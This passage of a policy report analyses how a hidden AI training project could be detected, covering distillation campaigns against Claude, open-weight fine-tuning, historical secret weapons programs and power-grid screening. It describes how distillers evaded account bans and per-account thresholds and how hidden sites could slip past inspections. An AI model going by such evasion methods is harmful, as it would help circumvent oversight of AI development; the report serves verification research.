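Some developers use much more text than the formula gives. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, between four and five times the formula's figure for a run of that size. At that rate, the two smaller projects could still take all their text from one open collection, but the project with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 80 trillion tokens. It could also reuse text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that a model can train on the same text up to four times with almost no loss in performance.

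The smallest project's text would be about 5 terabytes, which an ordinary one-gigabit connection can download in about 12 hours. The host of the collection would have a record of the download, but universities and start-ups download the same files.

A team that wants other text has to scrape it, which means using a program to copy web pages in bulk. If a page holds 1,000 tokens, 18 trillion tokens would take 18 billion pages, or about 1.9 billion a month for 290 days. That is close to what Common Crawl, the nonprofit whose archive supplies most open collections, fetches each month. Many websites would notice a new crawler of that size. But search engines and AI companies crawl all the time, and a website owner's server logs show only the internet address each request came from.

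Data licensing deals are known to the publisher and sometimes to its investors. In its 2024 share prospectus, Reddit disclosed data licensing deals worth $203 million in total. A hidden project is more likely to buy problems and answers written by experts, or training environments. These are simulated tasks where a program checks whether the model succeeded. The seller knows who is paying, and the experts can see which skills the customer wants. An authority could ask sellers for their customer lists, as it might ask chip dealers.

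This signal is weakening because developers now use AI models to produce much of the material. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Alibaba used Claude to help develop its training environments, and Z.ai used it to write tasks, supply solutions and score training data. Anthropic, as Claude's provider, has the records of that work.

### Distillation as providers see it

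Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. A team distilling a competitor's model usually has to send questions to the competitor's computers, where the competitor can look for them.

The first detailed account of such a search was Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). Anthropic, which does not sell access to Claude in China, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and Claude's answer. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

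A single request of this kind looks harmless. Anthropic noticed the campaigns because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations on the same prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at a few valuable abilities such as coding. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and synchronized their requests. Anthropic worked out who was responsible from request metadata, which led to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic also compared the timing of the requests with the company's public product plans.

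The September report accuses seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five. The periods are when Anthropic counted exchanges, so the campaigns may have run longer.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million | nearly 5,000 in the first of two groups |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
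| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 | not given |
| Z.ai | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 | 273 in one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 | more than 1,500 |

Counting requests per account would have missed some of this. In the ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude and displayed the answers as if its Kimi model had written them. Each account averaged fewer than six requests a day, fewer than many ordinary customers send. Anthropic therefore looks for links between accounts and tries to trace a whole network to one organization.

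Banning accounts did not end the largest campaign, which was Alibaba's. When Anthropic banned one group of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its requests to another. In a letter dated 10 June, Anthropic had already told two senators about 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. The September total implies more than twice that daily rate. Either the campaign grew after Anthropic caught it, or Anthropic at first recognized only part of the traffic.

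Detection has also been slow. According to a September 2026 advisory by three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, DeepSeek has been doing this since at least late 2024. DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, about a year before Anthropic's first disclosure. Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training, but MiniMax carried on. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

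The agencies advise providers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions with usage on the scale of a large company's. They also want providers to compare records, because a campaign spread over several providers can look small to each.

Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. Anthropic has published totals and examples but not its logs, and it has a commercial interest. The agencies' advisory contains at least one error. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in late September 2025. Other providers have made similar complaints, though. According to Just Security, an online forum on law and policy, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and Google reported attempts to extract the abilities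 of its Gemini models.

### What the accused companies replied

None of the three companies accused in February had responded when the news site TechInformed published its story, and Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters in June. 林 (2026), in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, reported that Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg in September and that DeepSeek did not answer a request sent outside office hours.

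In July, US officials accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build its Kimi K3 model. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied publicly and sarcastically that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, according to Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. Outside experts complained that the officials had given no evidence. The short gap between the releases makes it very unlikely that Moonshot pre-trained K3 on Fable's answers, but it doesn't rule out a late round of fine-tuning, which can take less than a day.

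China's Ministry of Commerce called the American accusations groundless. It described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). In its first reply about Moonshot, the ministry had also denied the distillation while arguing that the practice is widespread in both countries, according to the translators' note in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Anthropic's head of threat research, Jacob Klein, told Bloomberg that Anthropic also improves its models through distillation, and objected only to doing it without permission.

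### Whether providers would notice a hidden team

These campaigns are a poor guide to a secret team of twenty people. Anthropic could name the companies partly because they had known staff and public product plans. If it noticed an unknown team, it might ban the accounts without learning who was behind them.

A small team could also send far fewer requests. The smallest campaign in Anthropic's two reports involved over 150,000 exchanges, and Anthropic says it got significant gains in its own experiments with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. A team that distills an open-weight model on its own chips sends no requests to any provider. DeepSeek's license for R1 expressly allows distillation, as 林 notes, and DeepSeek itself used R1's output to train smaller models built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama.

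A provider may learn more from a team's everyday work. By Anthropic's account, the Chinese company SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. In another case, an employee of a Chinese technology company asked DeepSeek's service to analyze internal documents. DeepSeek passed the request to Claude, so Anthropic received the full specifications, organizational structure and strategic goals of the technology company's flagship AI program. If a hidden team's engineers use outside AI services, they may reveal the project to a company they have never dealt with.

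The provider would still have to recognize the evidence it had. Anthropic recently searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Investigators could easily look into 35 cases, but searching ordinary customers' accounts for a private team would produce far more false alarms, and customers would have good reason to object.

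For declared projects, inspectors would not need a provider's help. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors identify the models, data and code used to make a declared model, which would show whether its developer had used answers from another company's model.

### Starting from an open-weight model

A team that starts from an open-weight model saves compute and avoids most of the work of gathering text. It also inherits design choices that another company has tested at great expense. It would start only about four months behind the best closed models, according to Epoch AI's June estimate.

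Downloading an open-weight model does not single anyone out, because such downloads are so common. Alibaba's open-weight models were downloaded more than 3 billion times in six months, or about 16 million times a day, and other developers have built more than 300,000 models from them, according to company figures in Fortune (2026).

A little further training can greatly improve a borrowed model's test scores. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues chose 1,000 difficult questions from a pool of about 59,000, collected step-by-step answers from one of Google's Gemini models, and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. The model's score rose from 27% to 57% on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest and from 49% to 60% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Part of the gain came from making the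 model continue reasoning when it would otherwise have stopped.

The run took about seven chip-hours, which would cost $19 at the October 2026 rental price. This excludes the cost of staff, failed attempts, and the questions and answers. At 40% of peak speed, the run used about 10^19 FLOP, a thousandth of the reporting threshold in the MIRI draft treaty. A provider is unlikely to pick out 1,000 requests from its normal traffic.

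The contest has only 30 problems, so the rise from 27% to 57% means nine more correct answers. Alibaba had also trained the original model on a large amount of mathematics, and the short run may mostly have taught it to use that knowledge. The experiment is good evidence that a tiny team can bring out abilities that an open-weight model nearly has, but it gives little evidence about whether such a team could take a model past the best closed ones.

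### Traces of a finished model

Once a team uses its model in the outside world, other people can observe the effects, as OpenAI suggested in 2016. Those effects are now harder to spot because the public can buy access to very capable models.

A team that sells its model needs customers and a way to take payment, so its existence is hardly secret. But a good service doesn't prove that its operator trained a strong model. Moonshot's customers received answers from Claude while believing they were using Kimi. An unknown company with a surprisingly good product may be reselling someone else's model, and investigators would need the large providers' records to find out.

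Cyberattacks leave evidence on the victims' computers, but an unusually fast and skilled attack may no longer suggest a powerful secret system. Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable guide to who is behind an attack, because individuals using commercial models can run operations that recently took a skilled team. In one case, a criminal group used AI agents to do nearly all the work of collecting over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours. The agents ran on Claude, so Anthropic had records. If investigators asked every major provider about an attack and none had records, the attackers might have used a hidden model, but they might equally have used an open-weight one.

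Exchanges and brokers know whose trades they handle, so a regulator could look for accounts with implausible profits. But some funds have made such profits without anything like today's AI. Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund returned an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, according to Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019). A hidden project could support itself on far smaller profits. Renting 1,000 H100s costs about $24 million a year, and a trading profit of that size would attract no attention.

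A team that uses its model only for its own research gives off none of these signs. Outsiders would have to detect it through its power use, hardware and staff.

Detection through use often comes too late, because the team has already built the model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. An authority that seized the computers therefore could not be sure it had the only copy. If the team built the model for a single attack, that attack might be the first visible sign.

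Detecting the project at this stage would still leave time to act if the team needed to use the model for a long period. Suppose a project with 10,000 H100-equivalents planned to run its model for a year as an automated researcher to develop a much stronger one, and sold access to an early version to pay for the work. If customers' reports led investigators to the site after three months, the authority would have nine months to act. The team could not easily move, because the site would draw about 15 MW throughout. A copy of the model might survive a raid, but anyone who had it would need to find thousands of chips to continue the research.

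## The record of secret weapons programs

Governments have tried for decades to find nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programs before anyone could use the weapons. These programs resemble hidden AI projects more closely than mining or smuggling do, because their organizers wanted a dangerous capability rather than a quick profit. Spy agencies and international inspectors also helped search for them, and would probably lead the search for a state's hidden AI project.

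### Six programs

Four of the six programs below were nuclear. A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which reactors produce, or uranium with an unusually high share of the rare form uranium-235. Enrichment raises that share, usually by spinning uranium gas at high speed in thousands of tubes called centrifuges. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most states promised never to make nuclear weapons.

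| Program | Work began | Exposed | Years hidden | Staff | Physical size | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, uranium enrichment | About 1982 | 1991 | 9 | Several thousand | Two large industrial sites and many workshops | Defeat in war, then a defector and inspectors |
| Iran, Natanz | 1985 (centrifuge work); about 2001 (site) | August 2002 | 17 (program); 1–2 (site) | Not public | Halls for more than 50,000 centrifuges | Dissidents or Western intelligence |
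| Iran, Fordow | 2006 (disputed) | September 2009 | 3 (disputed, 2 to 7) | Not public | Tunnels for about 3,000 centrifuges | Western intelligence |
| Syria, reactor | About 2001 | 2007 | 6 | Not public | One main building, about 47 meters square | Photographs from inside |
| Soviet Union, Biopreparat | 1974 | 1989 | 15 | 30,000–40,000 | Five main institutes, eight plants | A defector |
| Aum Shinrikyo, sarin | 1993 | November 1994 | 1.5 | A few chemists and their helpers | One three-story building | Chemical residue in soil |

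Iraq hid its nuclear weapons program while IAEA inspectors were visiting the country. Baker (2023) writes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that part of the secret work went on in buildings next to the ones the inspectors checked. Outsiders learned how far Iraq had come only after a US-led coalition defeated it in 1991. An Iraqi engineer who defected described the enrichment equipment, and inspectors then photographed trucks carrying some of it away.

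The start date for Natanz depends on whether one counts from the beginning of Iran's centrifuge program or from the beginning of work on the site. According to Arms Control Today, Iran first said that the program began in 1997, then admitted that it began in 1985. Work on the site started only around 2001. News reports revealed the site in August 2002, and the IAEA's director planned to visit that October but did not get there until February 2003 (IAEA 2003). Most accounts credit an Iranian dissident group with the discovery, but Baker is more persuaded by analysts who argue that American intelligence had already told the IAEA.

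Analysts disagree even more about Fordow, a plant inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Iran told the IAEA about it in a letter dated 21 September 2009, four days before the United States, Britain and France announced it. By most accounts, Iran wrote only because it had learned that Western intelligence knew about the plant. The IAEA dated the first tunnel work to 2002, according to VOA's *IAEA*, while Iran said construction began in 2007. Brannan's *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date* used commercial images to place the start between January 2006 and June 2007.

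In several cases, exposure also came after the first suspicion. American officials said in 2009 that they had been watching Fordow for years. They had noticed the Syrian building by 2006 but did not know what it was until photographs of the interior arrived in 2007. Israel bombed it that September. The dates in the table mark exposure, so they overstate how long intelligence agencies took to notice something odd.

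### How long discovery took

The programs stayed hidden for 1.5 to 17 years, with a median of 7.5. Counting Natanz from the start of construction instead of the start of centrifuge work lowers the median to 4.5 years. Both medians are longer than a hidden AI project would need. With 1,000 H100-equivalents, for example, a team could build a model like DeepSeek-R1 in 1.5 to 3.5 years, including experiments.

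Six cases can't support much more than that. Even if they were a random sample, the 97% confidence interval for the median (1 − 2 × 0.5^6) would run from the shortest time to the longest, or 18 months to 17 years.

The sample is also biased toward quick discovery, because it leaves out programs that nobody has found. Adding two programs that stayed hidden for more than 17 years would raise the median from 7.5 years to 12, and adding four would raise it to 16. A smaller bias works in the opposite direction, because people remember the programs that embarrassed inspectors and forget the ones that police or spies stopped early.

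Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear programs remain undiscovered. States usually want nuclear weapons for deterrence or prestige, which they get only if others know about the weapons, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid. The first reason is weaker for AI, because a hidden team that wants to use its model for research or a single attack gains nothing by announcing it. The second could still apply to a state's AI project.

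Large programs did not come to light sooner than small ones. Biopreparat had the most staff of the six and lasted 15 years, ten times as long as Aum Shinrikyo's sarin program. But the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the first atomic bomb, was also large and leaked early. It employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* Moscow had the British report on the bomb's feasibility before the project formally began in 1942. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* reports that spies then passed about 10,000 pages of technical material to the Soviet Union. One of them, Ted Hall, was a 19-year-old physicist who volunteered his services. The project needed every talented physicist it could get, so American counterintelligence could not be selective.

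A hidden AI team short of skilled recruits would face the same problem. Counting the Manhattan Project as a seventh case with a delay of zero would lower the median from 7.5 to 6 years.

### Biopreparat

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or producing such weapons but does not provide for inspectors. Two years later it set up Biopreparat, which outwardly belonged to the civilian pharmaceutical industry. It included five main research institutes with a military focus, three pilot plants and five production plants that could make either ordinary products or weapons. The institute at Obolensk, near Moscow, had at least forty fermentation tanks, each two stories tall. Satellites could photograph the buildings, but companies grow bacteria in similar tanks to make vaccines and antibiotics.

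The clearest early clue came from a different part of the Soviet weapons effort in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies doubted this, but some Western scientists found it plausible, and Russia did not admit military responsibility until 1992. The agencies had evidence of a violation for ten years without learning which organization was doing most of the weapons work.

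Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. His account implied a program ten times larger than Western governments had suspected. American and British experts visited several sites in January 1991, but their hosts denied that the work was for weapons, and the visits were inconclusive. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's former first deputy director, confirmed Pasechnik's account after moving to the United States in 1992.

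Biopreparat kept its secret despite its size because very few of its staff both understood the whole program and could reach a foreign government.

The closest AI equivalent to the Soviet program would be a state project that did its forbidden training inside known companies and data centers, most plausibly with 10,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents. Satellites would find the buildings as easily as they found the Soviet plants. But an authority would need an insider or the right to inspect to learn what the chips were doing, and in the Soviet case an insider came forward only after 15 years.

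### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a wealthy Japanese religious group with about 10,000 members in Japan. In 1993 it began making sarin, a nerve agent, at its compound in Kamikuishiki, a village near Mount Fuji. Its sarin program is the only one of the six programs that no government ran, which makes it the best comparison for a small private AI team.

The authorities had many warnings:

- In 1989 a lawyer who was campaigning against the group disappeared with his wife and baby son, and an Aum badge turned up in their home.
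- In the summer of 1993 neighbors of an Aum building in Tokyo complained of a foul smell. Officials took a sample of fluid from the outside of the building, but scientists did not identify anthrax in it until 1999.
- On 27 June 1994 the group released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. Police concentrated on a local man who kept chemicals at home, and whose wife was among the victims.
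- In July 1994 people living near the Kamikuishiki compound complained of fumes.
- In November 1994 police chemists found traces of sarin production in soil from beside the compound.
- On 1 January 1995 a national newspaper reported the soil finding.

Police planned a large raid on Aum Shinrikyo for 22 March 1995. The group expected it, and on 20 March its members released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands.

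Aum Shinrikyo escaped detection in the strict sense, since it killed people in Matsumoto before anyone connected it with sarin. This was mainly because of how the authorities responded to the signs. Different police forces handled the missing family, the Matsumoto attack and the compound, and each had only part of the evidence. Police were also cautious with Aum because it was a legally recognized religious group. Japan had no law that specifically banned making sarin until April 1995, so even after the soil finding there was no obvious charge.

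A small AI project could benefit from the same gaps. A landlord might notice the heat, a chip dealer might notice the order, and a former colleague might notice the job offer, but none of them is currently required to tell an authority that collects such reports. The team might not be breaking any law under current European and Californian rules. Japanese police took four months to get from the soil finding to the planned raid, which is long enough for 1,000 H100-equivalents to complete the final training run for a model like DeepSeek-R1.

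Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway partly to disrupt a police investigation of the group. The operators of a hidden AI project might likewise use or release their model early if they learned of a planned raid.

### Who found the hidden sites

Inspectors rarely found secret nuclear sites by themselves. Baker counted four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities, and the agency's ordinary procedures did not begin any of these investigations. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the agency acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it used special powers that the UN Security Council granted after the 1991 Gulf War.

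The original inspection agreements were not designed to find undeclared sites. Baker reports several explanations from experts: negotiators assumed that intelligence agencies would find and report secret facilities, that most states could not build a complete nuclear industry alone, and that states would not accept inspectors who could go anywhere, and they knew of no good method for finding hidden sites. The same four assumptions would be easy to make about AI, except that the second would be that most states could not train a capable model alone.

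After Iraq, the IAEA negotiated a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors follow up suspicions at almost any location in a state that accepts it. Baker knows of no state that built a secret plant for making nuclear fuel or bomb material while under this protocol. But hardly any state under it has tried to get nuclear weapons, so Baker considers it nearly untested. Checks are also slow. For 2021, the IAEA had not finished checking for undeclared activities in 60 of the 132 states where both the protocol and the earlier agreement were in force.

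An intelligence agency that searches for hidden sites will also find many innocent ones. IPS's *New Doubt Cast on U.S. Claim Qom Plant is Illicit* (2009) quotes Brannan saying that the early tunnels at Fordow looked like many of the hundreds of others that the Iranian military maintains. An analyst who saw images of the site in 2004 would have had no reason to single out Fordow.

The most damaging false alarm was about Iraq. Intelligence agencies that had underestimated Iraq's weapons program before 1991 overestimated it in 2002. The United States and Britain invaded in 2003, partly because of weapons stockpiles that turned out not to exist. A treaty that allowed attacks on suspected AI projects, as the MIRI draft does as a last resort, would risk the same mistake, and AI sites are harder than weapons sites to tell apart from harmless ones.

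### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

Enriching uranium scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can collect with a cloth wipe, sometimes years later. The IAEA found such particles at three sites in Iran that the government had not declared. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. Once the operators remove the chips, nothing in a data center shows what they computed, so inspectors would have to rely on records. Scher points out that researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments, so a search of their files may find such records if inspectors already know whom to search.

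A nuclear explosion shakes the ground, and an international network of about 300 sensor stations detected all six of North Korea's known tests. A hidden AI team can test its model without anyone outside noticing.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) explains that inspectors focus on the production of bomb material because it requires large, visible plants, while a team can design and assemble the weapon in a small laboratory. For AI, large-scale pre-training is the visible step, and post-training is closer to the laboratory work. But anyone can download an open-weight model, whereas bomb-grade uranium is not publicly available. A team that starts from such a model skips the step that would have been easiest to see.

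In two respects, a secret AI project is easier to detect than a secret nuclear program. Baker notes that uranium and nuclear equipment come from many places, while only a handful of companies make advanced chips. Uranium-235 also keeps almost indefinitely, whereas chips become outdated. If performance per watt improves 1.6-fold a year, the rate that Scher and Thiergart cite, a five-year-old chip does about a tenth as much work as a new one for the same electricity. A hoard of chips therefore becomes more conspicuous for the work it can do as it ages, although it could still cross a fixed compute threshold.

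Chips hidden before tracking began would remain a problem. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a proposed deal between the United States and China. It reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% of the 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's count would be about 300,000, enough for three projects with 100,000 H100-equivalents each or 3,000 projects with 100 each. The AI Futures Project expects such projects to progress slowly. In its scenario, a hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has 200 million.

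The IAEA spent roughly $150 million on verification in 2022, less than the cost of the hardware for one project with 10,000 H100-equivalents. It visits declared sites every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, to catch a theft before anyone could finish a bomb. No international body inspects AI development, and one that did could not simply copy this timetable. The next table shows how quickly each of the four projects could reach 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit, at 40% of peak speed. The last column applies random sampling, another nuclear inspection method, to a hypothetical registry of all 20.2 million chips.

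| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Registered chips to check for a 95% chance of finding one missing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 290 days | 600,000 |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 60,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 6,000 |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 600 |

Monthly visits would be enough for the smallest project and barely enough for the next smallest. For the two larger ones, inspectors would need instruments that run continuously, or records that the operator could not alter between visits.

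Random sampling, by contrast, detects large diversions more easily than small ones. Baker describes how inspectors could pick serial numbers at random and ask the owner to produce those chips. If a hidden project had taken 100,000 chips from registered sites, checking 600 would probably reveal at least one missing chip. If it had taken only 100, inspectors would have to check 600,000 for the same chance of finding one. If one registry entry in a thousand had a clerical error, those checks would turn up about 600 errors and only about three missing chips. Sampling also cannot detect chips that never entered the registry.

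### Baker's conclusion and later work

Baker did most of the 2023 study as an independent contractor for OpenAI's policy research team. It considers treaties on AI training that uses thousands of specialized chips, with monitoring features built into the chips. Baker expresses "qualified optimism", arguing that with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of checking such a treaty would be no worse than ones nuclear inspectors have already overcome. For example, states worried that inspectors would steal secrets, but nearly all of them disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept their nuclear missiles.

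Baker considers two preparations most important. Engineers would have to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing their owners' data. Governments would have to set up an incomplete inspection system early, with powers they could extend quickly once they had the political will, since each of the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of a weaker one.

The historical evidence supports this argument better for declared sites than for hidden ones. Baker found no case, in about 50 years and dozens of countries, of a state trying to divert a large amount of nuclear material from a site under full IAEA inspection. Several states built secret sites instead. A chip registry with inspections might similarly push violators toward unregistered hardware, which Baker's system would have to find through production tracking and intelligence work.

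*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) builds on the analogy by adapting several of the IAEA's methods to AI, such as the use of satellite images and customs data. It also suggests that a government could get another country's power-grid data through espionage. In later work with colleagues at RAND, Baker is more cautious about how soon inspectors could be confident.

Allison and Herzog warn that detection of secret nuclear programs has improved in jumps, usually after a crisis, while the technology that helps people hide them has improved steadily. They write about AI as an aid to nuclear proliferators rather than about hidden AI projects, and the scores in their model of hiding and detection are assumptions, but the history is still relevant. The world learned of the gap in detection in Iraq before Iraq had a bomb. An AI inspectorate might not learn of its own gaps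 before a secret project succeeds.

Scher is more pessimistic than Baker, arguing that AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programs. Their views conflict only partly, because Scher is mainly concerned with experiments on a handful of chips and Baker with training on thousands. Baker's optimism could apply to projects with 10,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents, and perhaps to one with 1,000. Scher's view is the better guide for a project with 100.

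Scher does recommend one practice from nuclear treaties that would help against the larger projects. From SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010, American and Soviet or Russian negotiators agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites and other monitoring equipment. The same clause in an AI treaty would make hiding a data center from satellites a violation, so inspectors could act on the concealment without first proving what the chips were for.

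## Combining the signals into an estimate

An authority will seldom get conclusive evidence from one source. It is more likely to have an odd chip order, an unusual electricity bill and a rumor about a job offer, and must judge how strongly they suggest a hidden project when taken together. To do that, it needs to know how likely its checks are to find a hidden project and how often they flag an innocent site.

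### Adding up the chances

Checks are independent when the failure of one makes the failure of another no more likely. In that case, the chance that at least one succeeds is one minus the chance that they all fail:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃)

Each p is the chance that one check finds the project within a year, and each additional check adds another factor. Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance that someone in a hidden project tells an authority, a 20% chance that someone traces its chips and a 20% chance that someone identifies its site. The project's chance of escaping all three is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.61, so the authority has a 39% chance of finding it in one year. Over two years, the authority's chance rises to 63%, compared with 36% if it had only a single 20% check.

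Each p must be the chance of detection, which is lower than the chance that someone notices a signal. If only half of the noticed signals reach an official who follows up in time, the three risks fall to 2.5%, 10% and 10%, and the two-year chance falls from 63% to 38%.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification and describe them as largely independent. Their claim is plausible partly because hiding from one check can expose a project to another. A team that spreads its chips over many small sites is harder to find from above, but it needs more accomplices, so whistleblower programs would still work against it.

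A government that protects a project can weaken several checks at once by closing its airspace, withholding utility records and frightening staff into silence.

Using average risks then overstates the chance of detection, as it does when leak rates vary between projects. Suppose half of all hidden projects have such protection and face yearly risks of 1%, 4% and 4%, while the other half face 9%, 36% and 36%. The averages are still 5%, 20% and 20%. If every project faced those average risks, the chance of detecting one would be 63% over two years and 92% over five. With the split, the chance of detecting a project picked at random is 51% over two years and 68% over five. Almost all the unprotected projects are detected within five years, but 63% of the protected ones remain hidden.

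Dependence between signals can also help the detector. A tip about a building gives an authority a reason to examine the building's electricity records, so one weak signal makes the next check more likely to succeed. This works only if the same people see both pieces of evidence. In the Aum Shinrikyo case, different Japanese police forces held different parts of the evidence.

### Why most flags are wrong

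Suppose one site in 10,000 is hidden, and a test detects 90% of hidden sites but wrongly flags 5% of the others. Among 10,000 sites, the test will probably flag the hidden one, along with about 500 innocent ones. On average, only about one flag in 550 is correct, because hidden sites are so rare that even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than discoveries.

The same test works much better on large sites because there are fewer of them. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide above 10 MW. If one of those were hidden, about one flag in 29 would be right. A small site with 100 H100-equivalents would be among the buildings that average more than 50 kW. The national model of American buildings used in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) has about 492,000 of these. If one of them were a hidden site, about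 one flag in 27,000 would be right.

An authority could visit only sites that fail several tests. With four independent tests of this quality, about nine in ten of the sites that failed all four would really be hidden. But a third of the hidden sites would pass at least one test and so would not be visited.

A test with fewer false alarms is a better solution, and Parshall proposes one based on load factor, a customer's average power use divided by its peak. Load factor is about 0.5 for most businesses and close to 1 for a cluster that trains around the clock. In a sample of 796 measured buildings averaging at least 50 kW, only six had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. Screening the 492,000 buildings in the national model at that threshold would flag about 3,700 if the sample is representative, or fewer than eight if the model is right.

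Either number is small enough for inspectors to visit every building. This makes detection look more feasible than Koopmanschap and Barten found it, since they concluded that a 100 kW load disappears among millions of mid-size customers. But the figures from the two sources differ by a factor of about 500, and the measured buildings are a convenience sample. Cold stores and telephone exchanges also run day and night, and any that the model leaves out would add to the number of buildings flagged. The method also requires access to meter readings or to monitors on the local network, which a foreign government would not normally have.

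Utilities already search for smaller loads than this. Sacramento's municipal utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kW, about a seventh of what Parshall expects a cluster of 16 H100s to draw. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued over this. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 GWh of electricity a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that there were up to 4,000 sites, each drawing 20 to 40 kW. The utility, BC Hydro, cut the theft by more than 80% by comparing the power it sent out with the power its meters recorded. That comparison wouldn't reveal a project that paid its bills, so an authority would have to rely on load factor.

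### What the follow-up has to do

Five inspectors could follow up 550 flags in a year, at two working days each. A visit would quickly show whether a building holds freezers or computers, but finding out what the computers are for would take longer. Inspectors would need the operator's records and separate interviews with staff, and they could also question people outside the project. Parshall points out that electricians, internet providers and facilities workers might notice an unusual installation.

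Visiting flagged buildings can miss a small cluster that shares a meter with a much larger business, because the combined load may look normal. Parshall therefore also considers random inspections. In the United States, about 235,000 sites use enough power to mask a cluster of 16 H100s. The table shows how many random inspections a year would give a certain chance of finding at least one site of a spread-out project within two years. It uses Parshall's harder case, in which small clusters may sit inside very large businesses.

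| Training run completed in two years | H100s needed | Visits a year for a 90% chance | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 200 | 33,000 | 40,000 | 53,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | about 2,000 | 5,400 | 6,700 | 9,800 |
| 10^27 FLOP | about 20,000 | 620 | 800 | 1,200 |

For comparison, the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, conducts about 30,000 inspections a year. Inspectors need fewer visits to catch a larger project because it has more sites, and finding any one of them is enough. In Parshall's easier case, the 95% figures are about 24,000, 2,600 and 270.

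The table assumes that inspectors always recognize a hidden cluster when they visit its site. If they recognized only half, they would need roughly twice as many visits. The calculation also leaves out sites that generate their own power and applies only where the authority can trust the grid's data. Almost every visit would be to an innocent business. Parshall notes that American law gives commercial customers less protection from searches than it gives households, and that officials could use administrative warrants.

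How high the chance of detection needs to be depends on the people the authority hopes to deter. By a standard result from inspection theory, which Parshall quotes, a rational team goes ahead only if

chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

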